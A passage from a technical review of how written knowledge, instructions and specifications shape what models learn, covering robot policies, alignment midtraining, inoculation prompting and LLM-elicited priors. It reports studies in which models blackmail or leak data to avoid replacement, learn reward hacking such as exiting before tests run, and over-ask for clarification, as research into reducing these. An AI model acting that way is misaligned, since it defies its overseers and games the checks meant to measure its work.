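More varied demonstrations address the cause. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene and varied the number of demonstrations of alternative tasks. Across four alternative tasks, the model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one demonstration per task and 22 of 40 with two. Lian and colleagues also regard collecting data from scenes that allow several tasks as the long-term solution, and present their own method as a way to get more out of existing data.

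### Learning what words mean without images

Another remedy is to hide the images for part of the training. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well an ordinary VLA followed simple directions such as "move upward to approach the target". It moved in the right direction in 98% of 100 cases with the usual image, 63% without an image, and 35% with an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement. Guessing would give 50%, so the model often followed the conflicting image instead of the words.

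Lin and colleagues then cut 9,560 existing demonstrations into short segments, each containing one basic movement such as lifting or pushing. A vision-language model proposed the segments and wrote an instruction for each, and people removed the poor ones, leaving 33,116. During pretraining, the policy received only the instruction and the robot's own state, such as the position of its arm, and had to predict the movement. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on ordinary demonstrations with images.

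Removing the image prevents the policy from using the shortcut. In the two kitchens, a policy that cannot see the walls can learn the right action only from the instruction, which now carries its full 0.69 nats of information. Cutting the demonstrations into segments also provides more examples of what words mean. The original demonstrations averaged 288 frames with one instruction each, while the segments average 46 frames.

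Lin and colleagues also pretrained a policy on the same segments with the images restored, to isolate the effect of hiding them. The table shows success rates after fine-tuning, as percentages. MetaWorld is another set of simulated tasks.

| Pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| Segments with images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Segments without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
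| Both kinds mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

On MetaWorld, pretraining without images gains 13 points and the same pretraining with images gains about 10, so most of the gain comes from the additional training or the shorter segments. On the real robot, hiding the images accounts for 33 of the 43 points gained. The robot had to press one of several buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine grid cells, and only the instruction identified the target. Each figure comes from 60 trials of a single trained policy, but a 33-point difference is too large to attribute to chance in those trials.

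Pretraining without images can teach a policy what "left" or "lift" means, but not which object is the mustard. The policy still has to learn what each named object looks like from data with images, and a familiar layout in that data can again make the names redundant.

### How far a command resembles expert knowledge

A command to a robot and an expert's statement about a curve both narrow down the right output, and a model learns what they mean from training examples. It may not learn this if its other inputs are enough to predict the output. If every sine task had come with a hundred well-placed data points, the INP could have predicted the curves without learning what "b = 3" means. It would then have failed on a new task with a statement but no data. Hiding a robot's images during pretraining makes the model rely on the command, just as including sine tasks with no context data makes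 the INP rely on the statement.

A command to a robot differs from an expert's statement in how it affects the right answer. The command is neither true nor false. It determines what the robot ought to do, so changing it from "open the cabinet" to "pick up the bottle" changes the right action. An expert's statement describes a function that stays the same whether or not the expert speaks, so changing "b = 3" to "b = 5" without changing the curve makes the statement false.

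Swapping the instruction is therefore a fair test of a robot but not of a model that predicts curves. A robot should follow a command however clearly it sees the room. By Bayes' rule, a curve model should rely less on a statement, even a true one, as data accumulate. If plentiful data show that b is 3, the model should give little weight to a statement that b is 5. Ignoring a redundant statement does no harm while the data remain sufficient, but it becomes a problem when a new task has too little data.

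## Written specifications that guide what language models learn from examples

Developers teach a language model how to behave partly by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which are example conversations with the intended responses. Demonstrations usually fit more than one principle. If every demonstration shows a refusal to write a fake invoice, the model could learn to refuse fraud or to refuse any request about invoices. Some developers therefore write down the principles they intend, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Training a model on text about such a document before fine-tuning can influence which principle it learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

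### How a document becomes an inductive bias

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, propose a training stage between pretraining on ordinary text and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

1. People write a specification, which states the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. A language model generates a varied collection of documents that discuss the specification.
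3. The model under development trains on these documents by predicting the next word, as in pretraining.
4. Developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations that follow the specification.

An ideal learner would combine the documents and the demonstrations by Bayes' rule:

p(v | D, S) ∝ p(D | v) · p(v | S)

where v is the value behind the behaviour, D is the demonstrations and S is the documents. If two values predict the demonstrations equally well, p(D|v) is the same for both, and only the documents can decide between them. Suppose the documents make one value nine times as probable as the other. The odds then stay at nine to one however many ambiguous demonstrations follow.

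The documents play the same role as "b = 3" does for an INP, but an INP learns from many tasks how to interpret a new statement. Midtraining uses one specification, which covers every later conversation. Training on it changes the model's weights, so developers have to retrain the model if they revise the specification. No stage of training pairs many specifications with the behaviour each one implies, so the model probably has to learn from pretraining how text about an assistant relates to the assistant's behaviour.

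The documents also need not be true when the model trains on them. Many describe the model as already behaving as the specification prescribes, a description that becomes true only if the training works.

### The same cheese preferences, two different values

Li and colleagues tested the method with demonstration conversations in which a model states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. The researchers wrote a specification for each explanation and trained a separate copy of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

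The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

The documents could have had this effect in two ways. They could change what the model learns from the cheese conversations, as a prior should, or they could make the model more pro-America by themselves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two by training six models with and without each ingredient. They then computed

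interaction = T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)

where T measures how strongly the model shows the value. If the documents added 0.2 to T whether or not the cheese conversations followed, the interaction would be zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
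| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions are clearly positive, and Gemma's for America is marginally positive. Chance could explain the other five. Llama has the largest interaction for America and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo has the largest for affordability and none for America. Each figure comes from a single training run, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four. Documents can therefore change what a model learns from demonstrations, but nobody can yet predict for which models and values.

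### From cheese to blackmail

A more serious test concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company data. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can undermine good judgement. Their demonstrations were single questions and answers, with no emails or tools, so the model had to generalise to a very different setting.

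The table shows how often each model took a harmful action, as a percentage. Baines and colleagues re-measured the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Re-measured | Qwen3-32B | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

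The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5-32B but a small one to Qwen3-32B, for which the demonstrations alone produced most of the effect. With enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents. Models trained on the documents still needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result.

The content of the specification also matters. Li and colleagues compared three versions with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as those explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. With only the rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% with only the rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

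#### When demonstrations contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-32B experiment after replacing some demonstrations with responses that violated the specification. With 2% replaced, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on documents, and from 44% to 65% in the one trained only on demonstrations. With 20% replaced, the model trained on documents reached 67%, about the same as before its training.

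They also built a fictional trading world in which a model assigns crews to voyages. The model can follow a written charter of rules for choosing crews fairly, or pick the cheapest crew. Both methods gave the same answer in all 8,192 demonstrations. After training on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the charter, the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the methods disagreed. That rate fell to 13% when 164 of the demonstrations (2%) showed the model picking a cheaper crew against the charter.

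Baines and colleagues treat both results as signs that midtraining is brittle, but an ideal learner would also produce the charter result. The other 98% of the demonstrations fitted both methods, so all 164 that could distinguish them favoured price. If the learner assumes that 10% of demonstrations are wrong, each of the 164 divides the odds in favour of the charter by nine. Two are enough to change the odds from nine to one in its favour to nine to one against. The Qwen2.5-32B result is more worrying, because 98% of the demonstrations in that case still supported the specification.

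### Two attempts on developers' own models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an earlier and less successful attempt. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). In these documents, fictional AI systems have an opportunity to misbehave but act well. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents in which the systems misbehave, and a third on neither set.

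All three copies then underwent reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar questions, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. This stage included no safety training, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the documents.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, where models chose the better action about 75% of the time after good examples and 60% after bad ones. On five of seven chat evaluations, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. Models trained on either kind also behaved at least as well as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment failures more salient to the model.

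Agentic tests, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, showed no significant difference on average. Further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did.

Google DeepMind reported a more positive result in June 2026, after adapting Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. The documents described a world in which Gemini shows a list of good traits, and the demonstrations showed Gemini displaying those traits in conversation. In one of the four safety tests, the model played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to make it endorse delusions. The demonstrations improved behaviour on all four tests. The documents improved it on most of them, often adding to the improvement from the demonstrations.

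For many weeks the team got no positive results from midtraining, and its early attempts often severely damaged the model's abilities. The first models to benefit could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

The demonstrations also had side effects. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and wrote examples of it doing so. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but all of them contained vague requests, so a model that always asked for clarification fitted them as well as one that asked only when the request was vague. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with these side effects.

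### Why the studies disagree

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, helps to explain the difference because it tested whether the effect of documents survives reinforcement learning. The study trained experimental versions of Claude on documents about its constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail in the email scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments with a small Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

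| Study | Model | Documents | Later training | Result on distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B | Discussion of a specification | Demonstrations of the specified behaviour | Large and small improvement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | Constitution and stories | General chat, then rewards for harmlessness | Improvement lasted |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini showing good traits | Demonstrations of the traits, mixed with ordinary chat | Improvement on most tests |
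| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Fictional AI scenarios | Reasoning tasks, no safety training | Little or no lasting difference |

OpenAI's documents may explain the difference in results, but probably not just because they were fictional, since Kutasov and colleagues found that 14 million tokens of fictional stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. A lack of reasons does not explain the difference either, because OpenAI's documents gave the fictional systems' reasons. Nor does too little text, since Li and colleagues obtained their savings with 41 million tokens, far fewer than OpenAI used.

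The studies differ more clearly in the training that came after the documents. In the three successful studies, it included at least some training in good behaviour, which the documents could help the model interpret. OpenAI's reasoning tasks rewarded correct answers and included no training of that kind.

Baines and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison in their trading world, using Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignment without written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points. But with written reasoning, reinforcement learning reduced the gain only slightly. Later training therefore affects the gain, but this experiment did not reproduce the near-complete loss that OpenAI found.

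The choice of tests also makes the studies look further apart than they are. OpenAI's good and bad documents led to different scores on only two chat evaluations. One of these was blackmail, where the good documents led to better behaviour, and Li and colleagues' main result comes from similar scenarios. OpenAI's broader set of tests shows that better behaviour in such scenarios need not make a model less likely to cheat on code or deceive users.

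The studies probably disagree mainly because they used different types of later training, though no one has tested this by swapping the documents and training stages between them. Such a swap would also show whether OpenAI's model had less room to improve, since it already behaved fairly well on the multiple-choice questions.

### Describing a trait so that the model does not learn it

Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in October 2025, supplies an explanation alongside the demonstrations, rather than before them as midtraining does. Developers use it to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. They instruct the model to show the trait during fine-tuning, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

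Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples, the resulting model reliably answered in French.

The method can also weaken the effect of a spurious correlation. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 2 or less. The test data reversed this correlation.

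An instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse. A designer who knows which spurious correlation to describe may therefore be able to reduce its harm without collecting exceptions to it.

The most important use of written specifications is to reduce emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, whether or not the model had previously trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

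#### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simple choice between Spanish and English illustrates this. If the model gives Spanish a probability p, the log loss on a Spanish answer is −log p, and the push on the network's raw score for Spanish is proportional to

1 − p

Without the instruction, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.95, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. Because the instruction already predicts the trait, training gives the model little push to learn the trait as a general habit, just as a robot can fail to learn to follow instructions when the scene already predicts the action.

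Wichers and colleagues found supporting evidence in four experiments. The more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. A fifth experiment used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompts produced no unwanted behaviour before training, but some still worked well as inoculation. Reduced surprise does not obviously explain that result.

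#### What the method leaves behind

Studies from 2026 show that inoculation often ties a trait to a context without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that had come to identify as Adolf Hitler through fine-tuning. After inoculation with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, none did so without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the instruction, the models identified as Hitler again in 90% of responses. With another inoculation prompt, even seemingly unrelated instructions could bring the behaviour back.

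*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to re-elicit the trained behaviour when it produces internal activations similar to those the training context produced. This similarity predicts re-elicitation better than similarity of wording or meaning does.

Part of the apparent benefit may come just from changing the prompt between training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeated seven earlier experiments and also tested irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, in place of inoculation prompts. Some of these sentences also suppressed traits. Inoculation often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Training with thousands of rephrasings restored much of the wanted trait, but in most experiments the unwanted trait increased as well.

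The method also works poorly when no prompt can produce the trait in advance. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached the adapter during fine-tuning and discarded it afterwards. This suppressed the trait in all three experiments where prompts had failed to produce it beforehand, including one where the trait was hate speech that the original model refused to write. However, the average results over nine experiments were too uncertain to show how much better adapters are than the alternatives.

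Suppressing a trait can also fail to teach the right behaviour. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a model that affirms users' false claims should learn to reject them and give the correct answer. Inoculation rarely produced such corrections on mathematics problems designed to rule out shortcuts.

### Understanding a specification or associating it with behaviour

An arbitrary prompt can work as inoculation if the model has learned to link it to the relevant behaviour. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to write in capitals when its prompt named it Alice, and in Spanish when its prompt named it Bob. Prompts that relied on these links then worked as inoculation, though they had not worked before this training. The markers for a and b in an INP also depend on a relation the model has learned.

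A specification is supposed to guide behaviour even in cases that no demonstration covers. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations, while the documents still covered all seven. In GLM-4.5-Air, compliance with the two omitted clauses was 53% with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

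But many of those documents contained worked examples. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two clauses with general descriptions of about the same total length, the gains shrank. In a test with an invented programming language, as fine-tuning progressed, models became less likely to use rules that were missing from the demonstrations. What models learn from the documents carries over to new cases, but much of the effect seems to depend on examples somewhere in training.

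Guiding a model with a document is even harder when the document conflicts with what the model has already learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, such as making a program exit before the tests can run. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. Reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks then taught the model to hack.

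Training on the documents did not stop models that learned to hack from misbehaving more widely, as it should have if the documents had changed what hacking meant to them. These models scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. An inoculation prompt expressing the same idea during reinforcement learning did prevent the wider misbehaviour in models that had not trained on the documents.

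A different set of documents did have an effect. Jose and Stastny used it to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and models that learned to hack also judged actions this way more often. The original model had no strong link between the two. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, although the two sets of documents also differed in subject and size.

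A model's ability to state a specification is weak evidence that the specification controls its behaviour. After training that included the 2% of conflicting demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, but mostly chose the cheaper crew. In the reinforcement learning experiment with written reasoning, Gemma sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

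Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But those models had all received similar training after they were trained on the documents. In the trading world, only the later demonstrations varied, and they changed the model's choices without much affecting its knowledge of the charter.

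## How to test whether a model has understood the knowledge

A language model can quote its charter word for word and then break it, so a test of understanding has to look at what a model predicts or does. Three claims about its predictions are easy to confuse:

1. The knowledge improves the score.
2. The predictions change as the statement says they should.
3. Both remain true when properties that went together in training vary independently.

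Testing a model only on tasks that resemble its training tasks can miss its reliance on a spurious correlation. One INP was trained on sine curves whose slope and oscillation had a correlation of 0.99. On new tasks with the same correlation, a statement such as "b = 5" reveals the slope as well as the oscillation, so the INP should easily beat its uninformed baseline. On tasks without the correlation, such statements made its zero-shot predictions far worse than the baseline's.

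The claim about how predictions change is harder to judge. Suppose the expert says "b = 5" instead of "b = 1". A learner that has absorbed the correlation will correctly predict faster oscillation, but its expected slope will also move from −1.4 to 1.4, even though the expert said nothing about the slope. Someone who measured only the oscillation would wrongly conclude that the learner had understood.

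### Comparing with an uninformed baseline

Comparing a model with an uninformed baseline on held-out tasks tests whether knowledge improves the score. This can expose knowledge overfitting, but a poor baseline can make knowledge look more valuable than it is. In *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 14 forecasting tasks and found that models given text sometimes did no better than the strongest models without it. Text helped most when the numerical part of the model was comparatively weak.

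*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, runs the same model twice, once with only past values and once with a description of the future as well, so it doesn't need a separate baseline. But a model that always received descriptions in training may do badly without one, which would exaggerate their value. Masking protects the INP from this problem. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* also notes that a description can add little where past values already allow an accurate forecast, so a small gain on such tasks doesn't indicate that the model misunderstood the description.

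Even a real gain does not show that a model uses the content of a statement. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three forecasting models that combine numbers with text, such as case counts with health reports. The researchers replaced the text and left every number unchanged. The table shows the percentage change in average squared error.

| Text input | AURORA | MM-TSFlib | TATS |
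|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| From another entry in the same field | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| From a different field | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Switched off | 0.00 | +1.87 | +7.54 |

MM-TSFlib and TATS both beat their text-free versions, but they did equally well with text about the wrong subject. The cause was a column in the dataset that holds simple numerical forecasts computed from past values. Both models mix this column into their output, and the switch that turns off the text also turns off the column. In TATS, the column makes up half of the final forecast. When Sridhar and colleagues removed only the column from MM-TSFlib, its error rose by 1.5%, close to the 1.9% from removing both.

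The dataset may be partly responsible, because its texts are so alike that the models' text encoders represent neighbouring entries almost identically, which leaves a forecaster little to learn from. But someone who saw only the baseline comparison would have attributed the whole improvement to the text.

### Changing the statement and keeping the data

Some forecasting models depend on the right text. In an experiment reported in *Fidel-TS* (2025), a model called FIATS did about as badly with text from random times as with no text. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) reports that language models forecast no better with a description of a different series than with no description.

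Swapping the knowledge at random shows that its content matters, but not that the model interprets it correctly. One robot policy responded to "red" by moving down, wherever the red object was, so it used the content of its instructions but misinterpreted it. A stricter test specifies in advance what each statement should change.

The three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) make such a test possible. Ignoring noise, they fit a curve ax + sin(bx) + c for any b between 0 and π, and each b gives a different answer in between:

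| Statement | Correct prediction at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.50 |
| b = π/2 | 0.71 |
| b = π | 1.50 |

All three statements are consistent with the data. A model that makes the same prediction whichever statement it is given is not using it, and a model whose predictions fall as b rises is using it incorrectly.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar checked more loosely, judging by eye that the INP's sample curves roughly matched the stated values. A numerical version would fit a sine curve to each sample and compare the fitted b with the stated one. It should also record the fitted slope, to catch changes that the statement did not specify.

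Real data rarely provide a correct answer for a changed statement. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) evaluates forecasts under conditions that differ from what happened. The researchers can score forecasts on artificial data by generating the future that the changed condition would have produced. In real data that future never happened, so a tester can check whether the forecast moves in a plausible direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount.

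### Breaking the training correlations

When properties are correlated in the training tasks, the test tasks must vary them independently to show whether the model can still use the knowledge without that correlation. The uninformed baseline must be tested on the same tasks, because removing the correlation can hurt its performance too. The test should also cover several amounts of context data, since even one context point can offset the harm from a moderate correlation.

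McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning not to Learn*, found a similar failure in a classification problem. The model must infer a property y, which is 0 or 1, from two measurements:

x₁ = b + 3y − z + large noise

x₂ = b + 3y + z + small noise

Here z is a nuisance whose relation to y differs between environments. An example is a medical device visible in an X-ray, which is a clue to which hospital took the image. The expert reveals b.

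Adding the two measurements cancels z and gives a method that works everywhere. But x₂ is much less noisy, so relying on x₂ alone works better in training. Suppose z averages 1 when y = 1 and −1 when y = 0. Then x₂ − b averages 4 when y = 1 and −1 when y = 0, which are easy to tell apart. If the relation between z and y reverses, those averages become 2 and 1, and a model fitted to 4 and −1 will often be wrong.

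Giving the model b makes this shortcut more precise, because it removes the uncertainty about whether a high x₂ comes from a high b. In McConnell's experiment, knowledge improved an INP's predictions in the training environment but made them much worse in a new one when there were few examples. This INP would also have passed the baseline comparison.

McConnell also proposes a remedy that gives more weight to training examples that go against the correlation and penalises the model for keeping information about z. With the best version, knowledge helped in both environments. The method needs the value of z for every training example, and McConnell tested it only on artificial data.

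Breaking correlations reveals only the problems a tester thought to look for. A tester can easily cover the three pairs formed by the parameters a, b and c, but the 312 bird attributes form 48,516 pairs, and some combinations may not exist in any real bird.

### Comparing with exact Bayesian regression

If the family of functions is known, exact Bayesian inference gives the correct prediction for any statement of expert knowledge and any data. Comparing a learned model's predictions with these shows how much of the available benefit the model misses, which a comparison with an uninformed baseline cannot show.

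On the sine curves, the exact Bayesian regression beat the INP even without a statement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also compared the two with knowledge. When the expert revealed b, they fixed b at that value in the regression and estimated only the other two parameters. The posterior has no simple formula because b is inside the sine, so they approximated it with NUTS, an algorithm that draws sample parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability.

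Given the same knowledge, the regression still predicted noticeably better than the INP, but the INP was more than 2,000 times faster, taking under 0.004 seconds per task compared with 8.6 for the regression.

Comparison with exact inference can also show how a network responds to different priors. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) describes a network that accepts a new prior each time someone uses it. On a small problem with an unknown mean and standard deviation, the researchers computed the exact posterior for different priors, so this statement swap had a known correct answer for every statement. The network's posteriors closely matched the exact ones in mean and spread.

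The trade-off between speed and accuracy is also becoming less severe. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained one network that takes a description of the prior and of how the data arise, and returns an approximate posterior. It was competitive in accuracy and needed far less computation per task than NUTS. Importance sampling, which reweights the network's samples by their true posterior probability, improved the results further. The network still needs a mathematical description of the problem, so it cannot start from an expert's statement in ordinary language.

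#### When to build the knowledge in

Building the knowledge in by hand is the better choice when someone can write down the form of the function and express the knowledge as a parameter value or a constraint, especially if breaking the constraint would be dangerous. It also suits problems with few related tasks to learn from, or with so few predictions to make that 8.6 seconds per prediction is acceptable.

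A learned mapping makes more sense when nobody knows the formula, the knowledge comes as ordinary text, and there are many documented tasks. A compromise is to have a language model turn the text into a prior and then compute the posterior with Bayes' rule. This makes the calculation correct, though the prior may still be wrong.

### An audit of priors from language models

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for priors about heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three got the direction of every effect right, for example predicting that added water weakens concrete. They were much worse at judging their uncertainty. Each assigned 60–65% confidence to the narrower of its two sets of heart-disease priors, but for Claude and Gemini the wider set agreed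 better with the data. ChatGPT's wider set was needlessly vague.

Zou and Liu (November 2026) reported a more thorough audit in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* Their task was linear regression with as few as 20 examples. A language model read the name and description of each feature, such as the floor area of a house, and supplied a prior mean and standard deviation for that feature's coefficient, which measures how much the prediction changes with the feature. They compared these priors with the best of several priors centred on zero, whose starting estimate is that a feature has no effect.

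#### Hidden names and wrong descriptions

When Zou and Liu hid the feature names and descriptions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also gave means at or near zero. The useful information therefore came from the names and descriptions. When they did not allow zero as an answer, Gemini produced a fixed pattern, usually positive for the first feature and negative for the second, and the signs were right about half the time.

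Hiding the names cannot show whether a model is using understanding or memory. Zou and Liu therefore collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after Gemini's training had ended. With 20 examples, Gemini's prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best zero-centred prior, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 examples. Gemini could not have memorised these sales, though it could have remembered what usually makes a house expensive.

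They then gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the prior followed the descriptions more closely than the columns. With one such prior, prediction error was 10% higher than with a standard zero-centred prior, as expected if the model had used the descriptions.

The same test failed when the original column names stayed in place. On 17 of 28 problems, shuffling only the descriptions left the prior almost unchanged, because the model relied on the names. More generally, a statement swap can make a model seem to ignore a statement it would otherwise have used if another part of the input carries the same information.

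#### Why asking twenty times does not help

Averaging several answers would help if their errors were independent. But the errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated questions, reworded questions or different companies' models. If each error has variance v and each pair has correlation r, the average of K answers has variance

v · (r + (1 − r)/K)

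With r = 0.95 and K = 20, this is 0.95v, compared with 0.05v for independent errors. In the experiment, the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

Treating the answers as independent evidence makes the prior narrower without making it more accurate. On a diabetes dataset, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true coefficients contained 76% when the prior used one answer and 10% when it used twenty.

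Much of the shared error arises because the language models tended to give the effect of each feature alone, while a regression coefficient measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Houses with more rooms usually cost more, for instance, but mostly because they are larger, so an extra room may add little value at a fixed floor area. On California housing data, this confusion accounted for 97% of the squared error in Gemini's prior means. Asking explicitly for effects with the other features held fixed hardly helped.

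#### Results on new problems

Zou and Liu also set rules in advance for choosing datasets and applied them to public collections. This gave 18 problems with 20 examples each. The elicited priors clearly helped on six, made little difference on eight and hurt on four. The improvements ranged from 1.7% to 7.4%, and the harm from 8.8% to 57%. The worst case was a simulated dataset about pollen whose description did not match how the data was generated.

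All 18 results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, and stronger models might do better. The comparison is also demanding, because the zero-centred competitor was chosen in hindsight as the best for each problem. But the possible harm was much larger than the possible gain, so users need a way to decide how much to trust a prior.

### When a wrong prior still helps

A prior can be wrong and still improve an estimate, provided that data are scarce. Suppose the prior for a coefficient has variance τ² and its mean is a distance δ from the truth. There are n observations with noise variance σ², and the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The expected squared error of the estimate is

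(σ⁴δ² + nσ²τ⁴) / (σ² + nτ²)²

The term with δ² comes from the prior's mistake, and the other term from noise in the data. Without a prior, the error is σ²/n. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives the number of observations at which the prior stops helping:

n* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

With σ² = 1, δ = 0.6 and τ² = 0.1, this is 1/(0.36 − 0.20) = 6.25. The prior helps with up to six observations and does harm from the seventh:

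| Observations | Error with the prior | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.149 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

The harm is small compared with the early benefit, and it fades as data accumulate. Stating the uncertainty more honestly removes the harm. If τ² is 0.2 instead of 0.1, then δ² is less than 2τ², so the same mistaken mean helps at every sample size. Overconfidence is a more serious fault than a moderately wrong guess because, in general, a prior mean can miss by up to 1.4 prior standard deviations without doing harm.

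The formula compares the elicited prior with no prior at all, but a zero-centred prior is a stronger baseline. If both priors have the same width, the elicited one is better exactly when its mean is closer to the truth than zero is.

### Letting the data set the trust

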